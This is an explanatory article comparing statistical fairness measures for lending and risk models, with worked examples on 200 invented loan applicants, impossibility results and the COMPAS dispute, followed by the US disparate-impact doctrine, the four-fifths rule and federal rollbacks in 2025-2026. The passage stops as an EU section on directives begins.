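# Legal definitions of discrimination and the choice of a fairness measure in US, EU and French law

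## What fairness measures count, and why mathematics cannot choose among them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people, and groups of people, justly. Most of the work concerns statistical models that predict something about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay. Banks, insurers, employers, courts and public agencies use these predictions to make decisions. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed dozens of numerical measures of fairness, nearly all of which compare groups. Lawyers assess the same models using legal definitions of discrimination. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and France wrote these definitions in words rather than formulas and tied them to protected grounds, which are characteristics, such as sex, ethnic origin or age, on which the law forbids discrimination.

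Someone who audits a model for discrimination must choose a fairness measure and be able to explain to a regulator or judge why it bears on the legal question. The choice matters because a model can pass one measure and fail another badly on the same data. Outside a few special cases, redesigning the model cannot remove this conflict.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

Part of the confusion arises because technical papers often use three distinct terms interchangeably. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) usefully separates them. Three staff members of the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises French banks and insurers, wrote this discussion paper, but it does not represent the ACPR's official position. The ACPR opened a consultation on it in July 2026 and also published it in French as *L’équité algorithmique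 dans le secteur financier*.

In their usage, a disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's outputs or performance. A loan model that relies on income will give different scores to groups with different incomes, but that difference alone does not establish bias or discrimination. A bias is a disparity that systematically departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy across groups. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the use, the harm, the rights at stake and the applicable law.

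Calling a disparity a bias requires a standard to judge it by, and naming that standard is much the same as choosing a fairness measure. An auditor who reports a gap in error rates, for example, has already decided to judge fairness by errors.

Chhun and colleagues also allow a firm's own ethics policy to set the standard, so their use of "discrimination" can cover more than the law does. In an audit that may end in court, it is safer to reserve the word for the legal finding. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that a statistical disparity is not necessarily discrimination, and that courts must decide whether a disadvantage is serious enough and whether it is justified.

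For a long time, lenders avoided the question by deleting the protected ground from the data, a practice known as fairness through unawareness. Chhun and colleagues regard it as obsolete. Modern datasets contain so many correlated variables that a model can infer the protected ground from proxies, which are unprotected variables that carry information about it. Their examples are postcode, type of telephone and spending habits. An auditor therefore has to examine the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

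### The group measures, on 200 loan applicants

Chhun and colleagues explain the measures using 200 invented loan applicants, half in group A and half in group B. In group A, 80 people repay and 20 default; in group B, 50 repay and 50 default. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, is 80% in A and 50% in B. In the formulas below, G is the group; Y is 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults; D is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A applicants who are accepted.

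**Demographic parity** means equal selection rates: the same share of each group receives the favourable decision.

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Auditors often express the shortfall as an impact ratio, the selection rate of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Technical papers tend to call this ratio "disparate impact", which is also the name of a separate US legal doctrine. A perfect predictor, which accepts everyone who will repay and nobody else, accepts 80 people from A and 50 from B, so its impact ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. A model that makes no mistakes can therefore miss demographic parity by a wide margin, because the formula does not include repayment. For the same reason, a bank could achieve demographic parity by approving half of each group at random. A variant, conditional demographic parity, compares selection rates only among people who share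 a factor accepted as legitimate, such as the same qualification.

**Equal error rates**, also called separation or equalised odds, depend on how borrowers actually behave. The model must accept the same share of defaulters in every group (the false positive rate) and refuse the same share of good borrowers (the false negative rate).

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

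The word "positive" can mislead here because its meaning depends on the field. In lending, a positive prediction means acceptance, so a false negative rejects a deserving applicant. In criminal justice, it usually means "high risk", so the harmful error is a false positive, which wrongly labels someone high risk. Some researchers require only that good borrowers have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, a weaker condition they call equal opportunity.

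Suppose a model accepts 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups. It accepts 72 good and 4 bad borrowers from group A, 76 in all, and 45 good and 10 bad borrowers from group B, 55 in all. The error rates are equal by construction, but the impact ratio is 55/76, or 0.72. Among those accepted, 94.7% repay in group A and 81.8% in group B.

That last gap is a failure of **predictive parity**: among people given the same prediction, the same share in each group should turn out to have the outcome. For accepted applicants the formula is

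P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The full condition, called sufficiency, also requires this equality among refused applicants (D = 0). Chhun and colleagues give a model that meets it. The bank accepts 80 people from A, of whom 76 repay, and 40 from B, of whom 38 repay, so 95% of accepted applicants repay in each group. Among those refused, 80% would have defaulted in each group. A loan officer could therefore interpret a decision the same way whichever group the applicant came from. Yet the model refuses 12 of B's 50 good borrowers and only 4 of A's 80, and its impact ratio is 0.50, lower than the perfect predictor's 0.625. So a model can fully satisfy predictive parity and still widen the gap that repayment behaviour alone would produce.

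If the bank instead imposes demographic parity, it might accept 65 people from each group, since the population contains 130 good borrowers. Group B has only 50 good borrowers, so at least 15 of its 65 loans go to defaulters. Group A has 80, so at least 15 of its good borrowers are refused. Even a bank with perfect foresight would make these errors, and a real model would make more.

| Model | Accepted, A / B | Impact ratio | Good borrowers refused, A / B | Defaulters accepted, A / B | Share of accepted who repay, A / B |
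|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 80 / 50 | 0.625 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% |
| Equal error rates (90% and 20%) | 76 / 55 | 0.72 | 8 / 5 | 4 / 10 | 94.7% / 81.8% |
| Predictive parity | 80 / 40 | 0.50 | 4 / 12 | 4 / 2 | 95% / 95% |
| Demographic parity, best case | 65 / 65 | 1.00 | 15 / 0 | 0 / 15 | 100% / 76.9% |

No real lender could fill in this table completely, because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. It can measure demographic parity from its decisions alone, and predictive parity among accepted applicants from its repayment records. It cannot directly measure error rates or the half of sufficiency that concerns refusals, because both depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders estimate this using methods called reject inference, with mixed success according to Chhun and colleagues.

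The recorded outcome may also be a poor proxy for what the model is meant to predict. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of crime prediction, where developers train models on arrests because nobody measures crime itself, and arrest rates differ strongly by neighbourhood and race. A model with equal error rates across groups when checked against arrests may still have quite unequal error rates for actual crimes.

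### Measures for the individual

All of these compare averages, and an average can look fine while particular applicants have good reason to complain. **Individual fairness** is the requirement that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a formula in 2012. For any two applicants x and x′,

Δ(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

M(x) is the model's treatment of applicant x, such as a probability of acceptance. Δ is the distance between two applicants' treatments, and d is the distance between the applicants themselves. If d is 0.02 for two applicants, their probabilities of acceptance may differ by at most two percentage points. Read strictly, the formula rules out any sharp cut-off, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it would get opposite answers. It suits graded outcomes, such as interest rates or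 probabilities, better than yes-or-no decisions.

Whether a decision counts as fair then depends on d, the measure of similarity. Grazioso and colleagues note that Dwork's group acknowledged this, and that d has to come from outside the mathematics. They cite an earlier remark by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that the precept of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides which resemblances matter. For example, someone must decide whether two applicants are alike if they have the same income, or if they have the same income after adjustment for a career break. Chhun and colleagues add that individual fairness presupposes training data that represent reality fairly. If the data understate how reliably members of B repay, treating people alike according to estimated risk reproduces the understatement. For practical reasons of this kind, they confine the rest of their paper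 to group measures.

The two approaches can conflict. The bank that accepts 65 people from each group refuses at least 15 people in A who would have repaid and accepts at least 15 in B who will not repay. This plainly breaches individual fairness if d measures the prospect of repayment, but it may not if d measures something else, such as effort relative to opportunity.

Under **counterfactual fairness**, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group.

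P(D<sub>A</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D<sub>B</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = A)

X is what the lender knows about the applicant, who in fact belongs to A. D<sub>A</sub> is the decision on the applicant as a member of A, and D<sub>B</sub> is the decision the model would have made had the same applicant been a member of B. The equality must hold for every x, and likewise for applicants who belong to B. If membership of B would have led to a different postcode and a lower salary, the comparison must change those as well as the group recorded on the application form. An auditor therefore needs a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of a person's file, and two competent auditors may well build different models.

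Counterfactual fairness counts as an individual measure, but Chhun and colleagues cite work by Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter that finds a form of equivalence between it and demographic parity, a group measure.

### Why the group measures conflict

In the table, every imperfect model satisfied one group measure and failed the others. A short derivation shows why this result does not depend on the particular numbers.

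Let p be the base rate of a group, TPR the share of its good borrowers whom the model accepts (one minus the false negative rate), and FPR the share of its defaulters whom the model accepts. Out of 100 applicants the model accepts 100 × p × TPR people who will repay and 100 × (1 − p) × FPR who will not. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of accepted applicants who repay. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

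PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the number of accepted borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. For the model with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, TPR/FPR is 4.5 in both groups, so any difference in the left side between the groups comes from p, the share of each group that repays. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 80/20, or 4, so 18 accepted borrowers repay for each one who defaults, or 94.7% of those accepted. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 1, so 4.5 repay for each one who defaults, or 81.8%.

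Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the same relation in another arrangement, with FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their FPRs, their FNRs or both must differ. A new cut-off or a retrained model can change which of these rates differ and by how much, but the equation holds for any model.

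There are two exceptions. The first is equal base rates, which make p/(1 − p) the same for both groups, so equal error rates produce equal predictive values. The second is perfect prediction, where no defaulter gets a loan. FPR is then zero, so we cannot divide by it, and all accepted applicants repay in both groups.

If a model has equal error rates across groups and no false positives, its predictive values among accepted applicants are also equal. A model that accepts 72 of A's 80 good borrowers, 45 of B's 50, and no defaulters meets these conditions. But of the 28 people it refuses in A, 8 would have repaid (29%), against 5 of 55 in B (9%). Here, only a model that makes no errors of either kind can have equal error rates and equal predictive values among both accepted and refused applicants.

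Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap between the selection rates works out as

(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the gap is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 percentage points, which is the difference between 76 and 55. It closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case, the model accepts good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless to the bank. The lottery that approves half of each group satisfies both measures in this way.

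Demographic parity and full sufficiency also cannot both hold when base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment shares among its accepted and refused members, weighted by the selection rate. If both shares and the selection rate are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too. Predictive parity, the looser form that looks only at accepted applicants, can coexist with demographic parity. For example, a bank could accept 40 people from each group, of whom 38 repay. Selection rates and predictive values among the accepted would then match, but the bank would have refused 42 applicants in A who would have repaid, compared with 12 in B.

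Chhun and colleagues write that no two of the three group criteria can hold together whenever base rates differ. This is slightly too strong, because a perfect predictor satisfies both equal error rates and sufficiency even with base rates of 80% and 50%. The exception will rarely help a bank, but if an audit report cites "the impossibility theorem" in this form, an opposing expert could point out that the statement is false.

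Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no. For such scores, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal in both groups. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in either group turn out to have the outcome. The other two, called balance conditions, require that the average score be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

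The 200 applicants show why. Let y be the average score of those who repay and x the average score of those who default. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal p, its share of good borrowers, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. For group A this gives 0.8y + 0.2x = 0.8, and for group B 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5. Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which requires a score that predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. With equal base rates the two equations are identical and have other solutions, the simplest of which gives everyone the same score. Equal base rates do not guarantee, however, that a given model is calibrated and has the same x and y in both groups.

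Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human loan officer's scores as well as a machine's.

A calibrated score does not even guarantee predictive parity once the bank applies a cut-off, as Chouldechova points out. Accepted applicants from one group may mostly score just above the cut-off while those from the other score well above it, and the two groups of accepted applicants will then repay at different rates.

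These results became well known largely through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Chhun and colleagues report large differences in its error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high risk; among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups, and ProPublica's own count supported this, with about 60% of higher-risk defendants in each group reoffending. Both sides were reporting true numbers, because in the data that Chouldechova analysed,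 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, equal predictive values rule out equal error rates at any cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so the disparity that ProPublica complained of remains.

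### What is left for the law

Mathematics does not favour ProPublica's measure or Northpointe's. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to resolve such conflicts, and Kirat and colleagues argue that the choice among measures is a social one, which existing law already partly embodies and which varies from place to place. In the ACPR paper, Chhun and colleagues hold that no family of measures should be preferred or excluded in every case. They think French and EU law does not currently seem to require demographic parity in financial uses. According to Grazioso and colleagues, neither of the EU's two main texts on data and AI, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, specifies how to measure bias, so the choice is left to providers, standards bodies and ultimately the interpretation of non-discrimination law.

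Discrimination law does at least involve comparisons. In the US, disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. In Europe, indirect discrimination covers neutral practices that put people sharing a protected ground at a particular disadvantage, again without justification. To apply either definition, someone must first decide whom to compare with whom. If group B complains about the bank, a court could compare selection rates among all 100 applicants in each group. It could compare false negative rates among only the 80 and the 50 who would have repaid. It could look at the people who got loans and ask whether the bank held one group to a stricter standard, or it could compare one refused applicant with one accepted applicant and ask what distinguished them. Which of these comparisons do the legal definitions require?

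## The US test: disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US courts usually start by comparing the selection rates of two groups. The claimant must also trace any gap to a particular practice, which the employer, landlord or lender may then justify. The courts developed these rules mainly under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

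### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Until 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, restricted Black workers at one of its plants to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company required a high-school diploma for the better-paid departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had neither the diploma nor the test scores continued to work satisfactorily in those departments.

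In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, because Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black than white workers only by showing that it related to job performance. Disparate-impact claims like this one differ from disparate-treatment claims, which allege that someone was treated worse because of a protected ground.

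The Court cited census figures and pass rates from another case, but no figures on Duke Power's own applicants. In that other case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Four years later, in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, the Court added that a claimant could successfully challenge even a job-related test by showing that another selection method would serve the employer without a similar racial effect.

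The Court made disparate impact harder to prove in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the canning line were not white, while most in the better-paid jobs were. The Court held that the people in the better-paid jobs should be compared with the people in the labour market who were qualified for them, not with the workers on the canning line. Claimants also had to identify the specific practice that caused any gap. The employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the claimants had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

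Congress reversed this last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that attacks much of the doctrine, sets out the resulting test in three steps:

1. The claimant demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected ground.
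2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that an equally effective alternative would reduce the impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

To "demonstrate" something under the Act means to produce evidence of it and persuade the court. The Act also has an exception that could matter a great deal for algorithms, which lets a claimant challenge a decision-making process as a whole if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Someone suing over a model in which hundreds of variables interact can therefore argue that the score itself is the practice being challenged, without identifying which variable is responsible. Where stages can be separated, a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage, as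 the Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982).

Courts apply a similar three-step test to housing, so it would cover the bank with 200 applicants if its loans were mortgages. The bank uses the model that satisfies predictive parity, which accepts 80 people from group A and 40 from group B. At step one, a claimant from group B relies on those selection rates. At step two, the bank answers that 95% of accepted applicants repay in both groups, so the model predicts what a lender needs to know. At step three, the claimant proposes the model with equal error rates, which accepts 76 and 55. That model would bring the bank three more borrowers who repay and eight more who default, so the bank will reply that it is not equally effective. The court would thus have considered selection rates, predictive accuracy and the difference between two models, and no single fairness measure covers all three.

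### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Congress never specified how large a gap in selection rates must be to show disparate impact. The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them in 1978 with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the Guidelines, the agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. If a group's rate is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest, the agencies will generally treat the gap as a sign of adverse impact. If it is higher than that, they generally will not.

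The rule holds only "generally", and the same paragraph lists several exceptions. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies called the four-fifths figure a rule of thumb that was "not intended as a legal definition". They used it to decide which employers deserved attention.

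The Guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to validate it, and they recognise three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related validity means that the data show scores predict important elements of work behaviour. Content validity means that the test samples the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means that the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as reasoning ability. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34, 19 and 25 "essential" items of documentation for the three kinds, respectively, and considers the burden unlawful.

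The Guidelines also define unfairness, though this definition is less well known. A test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores does not correspond to a difference in job performance. This definition is much closer to measures that use actual outcomes, such as equal error rates and predictive parity, than to a comparison of selection rates. The 1978 Guidelines therefore support two different measures, one for detecting an impact and another for examining the test that produced it.

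Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as binding, and they often ask whether chance could explain the gap. In two 1977 cases, Castaneda v. Partida on jury selection and Hazelwood School District v. United States on hiring teachers, the Supreme Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. For the model that accepts 76 of 100 people in one group and 55 of 100 in the other, the impact ratio is 0.72 and the gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, so it fails both tests. If the bank had accepted 15 of 20 and 11 of 20, the ratio would be almost the same, 0.73, but the gap would be only about 1.3 standard deviations.

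In large samples, a difference can be statistically significant even when the impact ratio is well above 0.8. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. More than 98% of Black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. A federal appeals court held that the officers had proved a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant across some 15,000 tests. It then sent the case back for the later steps. An auditor working to US law therefore has to report both the impact ratio and the statistical significance, since a ratio well above 0.8 would not rule out a finding of disparate impact in such a court.

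### From rule of thumb to machine-learning measure

Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formula in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which they first posted in 2014. In the notation of the loan example, with B as the disadvantaged group, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) ≤ 0.8

They then used the formula to examine data before anyone had built a model. To measure how well the variables act as proxies for the group, they used the balanced error rate. This is the average of two error rates, one for members of A and one for members of B, when guessing each person's group from the variables. A rate of one half means the guesses are no better than a coin toss.

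The link to the four-fifths rule takes a few lines. Let a and b be the shares of groups A and B that a model accepts, and suppose that it fails the test, so that a is at least b/0.8, or 1.25b. Now guess that everyone accepted belongs to A and everyone refused belongs to B. The guess is wrong for a share 1 − a of group A and a share b of group B, so

balanced error rate = (1 − a + b) / 2 ≤ 1/2 − b/8

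Any model that fails the test therefore makes it possible to guess group membership with an error of at most 1/2 − b/8, where b is the share of group B that the model accepts. For example, if a model accepts 76% of the other group and 55% of group B, the error is 0.395, below the limit of 0.431. If nobody can guess the group from the variables with an error that low, any model that uses only those variables and accepts a share b of group B will pass. Feldman and colleagues also proposed altering the variables until they no longer reveal the group. For employment tests, this may conflict with the 1991 Act's ban on adjusting scores by group.

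The mathematics is sound and useful for finding proxies, but the formula covers only a small part of the doctrine. It applies to a set of decisions, so it does not identify the practice that produced the gap. An employer whose final hires fail the test may have used a biased CV filter, used a biased interview panel, or advertised where few qualified members of one group would look. Under Title VII, the claimant must separate these causes unless the process cannot be broken into parts for analysis.

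The formula also leaves out justification. By the formula, even the perfect predictor in the loan example has disparate impact, because its ratio of 0.625 is below 0.8. In court, the bank would have a strong defense at step two, as long as repayment was the right thing to predict and the repayment records were reliable.

The formula also evaluates one model at a time, whereas the third step requires comparing at least two. A model with a ratio of 0.85 passes even if the developer tried another that was equally accurate and had a ratio of 0.95. A claimant who had shown a statistically significant impact could cite that second model as a less discriminatory alternative. Software libraries such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 nonetheless call the ratio "disparate impact". When an audit report gives "disparate impact: 0.72", that figure is evidence for only part of the first step.

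### What federal agencies have withdrawn since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which states a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". (The ACPR paper by Chhun and colleagues wrongly dates the order to August.) According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directed the Justice Department and the EEOC to review their pending cases. It also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the same standard. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the effect has varied with how much each area of law depended on agencies.

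The change was greatest under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money, such as police forces, schools and transit agencies. The Supreme Court has read Title VI itself to forbid only intentional discrimination. The ban on discriminatory effects came from agency regulations, and private claimants have been unable to sue under those regulations since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001). On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the effects provisions from its own regulations, with immediate effect. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Labor Department has issued a similar rule, according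 to HR Dive. The repeals removed the federal route for effects claims under Title VI against bodies funded by these departments.

Disparate impact is more contested in credit. Since 1977 the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised an "effects test" modelled on Griggs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change. The new official commentary covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals", so a lender whose model found a proxy by itself can now argue that nobody intended it.

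The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress had Griggs in mind when it wrote the credit law, and the committee reports of the time support this. The wording of the law gives the argument less support. In Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing by relying on statutory wording that refers to the consequences of actions. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the credit statute lacks the usual wording of this kind and says the Court may well side with the bureau. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn the rule but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

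The federal housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulations on discriminatory effects (HUD, 2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that this would leave the courts to develop the standard. Disparate-impact liability would survive, because the Supreme Court based it on the Fair Housing Act itself in *Inclusive Communities*. The Act also covers home loans, so a mortgage model could still face a federal disparate-impact claim, while a credit-card model could not under the CFPB's reading.

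### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can remove it from the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel has tried to narrow it. In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the office whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them, and on 9 June it replied that they were not. Executive agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts are not bound by them.

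The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will adjust its decisions by race to even out the numbers. It believes New Haven did this when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam, which led to Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The office adds that the government may not push employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise. To keep the statute constitutional, the office reads it as a way of detecting hidden intent to discriminate. It relies on Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office then sets out three "corrections".

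The first concerns business necessity. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that common requirements are job-related. The office's examples include aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the requirements that the Supreme Court rejected in Griggs v. Duke Power. In the 1991 Act's purpose clause, Congress said it was codifying business necessity as the Court had explained it before Wards Cove. The office's standard is looser than the one in Wards Cove itself, where a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way".

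The opinion is closer to settled law on causation, since the Act already requires claimants to show that a particular practice causes the impact. The office would have them set out facts supporting this when they first file suit. This is hard to do when the practice involves an algorithm, because a rejected applicant rarely knows which variables the employer's software used or how other applicants fared. The opinion does not discuss the Act's exception for processes that cannot be separated into parts.

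The third correction would require every claimant to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, and the employer's assessment would prevail if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. But the Act joins the alternative to the rest of the test with the word "or", so an employer that cannot justify its practice at step two loses even if the claimant has proposed no alternative.

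The idea that the doctrine exists to uncover intent also fits the statute poorly. In Griggs the employees won despite a finding of no intent. The office fairly replies that Duke Power's history of segregation made this finding doubtful. But when Congress allowed damages for intentional discrimination in 1991, it expressly excluded practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact, which makes little sense if the two are forms of the same wrong. The opinion is a weak account of existing law, but it is more plausible as a forecast, because in Callais the Court had just narrowed another statute about discriminatory results in much the same way. If the Court does the same to Title VII, a low impact ratio will be weak evidence by itself, and many cases will depend on whether an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity can be found.

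In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, Lucas welcomed the opinion as a source of clarity. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that on 17 September fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them. The guidance covers employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare, and it addresses the federal campaign as a whole more than the opinion's particular arguments.

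The EEOC has been rescinding its own guidance. In July it withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had given employers a good-faith defence (DirectEmployers, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its rules for government hiring, effective 31 July.

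The EEOC's repeal of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, had reached White House review by October 2026, the last step described in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Anyone citing the rule in an audit should check whether the final text has appeared. Repeal would not bind the other agencies that use the Guidelines. The law firm Ogletree notes that repeal would leave the statute unchanged but deprive employers of a recognised way to defend a validated test.

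Some of the data needed for these claims are also at risk. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies give the make-up of their workforce. The duty to keep records under the Uniform Guidelines is separate, and the government has renewed its approval of that record-keeping until 30 June 2029. DirectEmployers advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for the information needed for these records.

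### Private suits and state law

A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue after receiving a right-to-sue notice, even if the agency disagrees with the claim or has declined to act on it. The judge then applies the 1991 Act and the Supreme Court's decisions, and does not have to defer to the agency's interpretation of the statute.

Private claimants have already used this route against hiring software. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant alleges that screening tools from Workday, a personnel software supplier, rejected him and others because of race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed in 2024. In May 2025, after the executive order, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. That claim rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel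 expressly excluded from its opinion.

State law covers some of what federal agencies have abandoned, especially in credit. The NCLC finds that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, and it describes those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. Some state statutes do not cover discriminatory effects, so a lender has to check the law in each state where it does business. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

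Title VII is an obstacle to any federal attempt to override such laws in employment. It preserves state discrimination law except where that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids, so the Attorney General would have to argue that state rules against discriminatory effects compel employers to discriminate. Some states are still adding protections, including Maryland, which amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to ban policies with a discriminatory effect.

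## The European and French tests: direct and indirect discrimination

EU discrimination law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. It defines discrimination mainly in directives, EU laws that each member state must write into its own legislation and may go beyond. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the directives when a national court sends it a question. The national court then finds the facts and decides the case, so the Court of Justice often explains how to compare two groups and leaves the national judge to decide whether the difference is large enough.

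### Which grounds and sectors the directives cover

The definitions hardly change from one directive to the next, but the coverage does.

| Directive | Protected grounds | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
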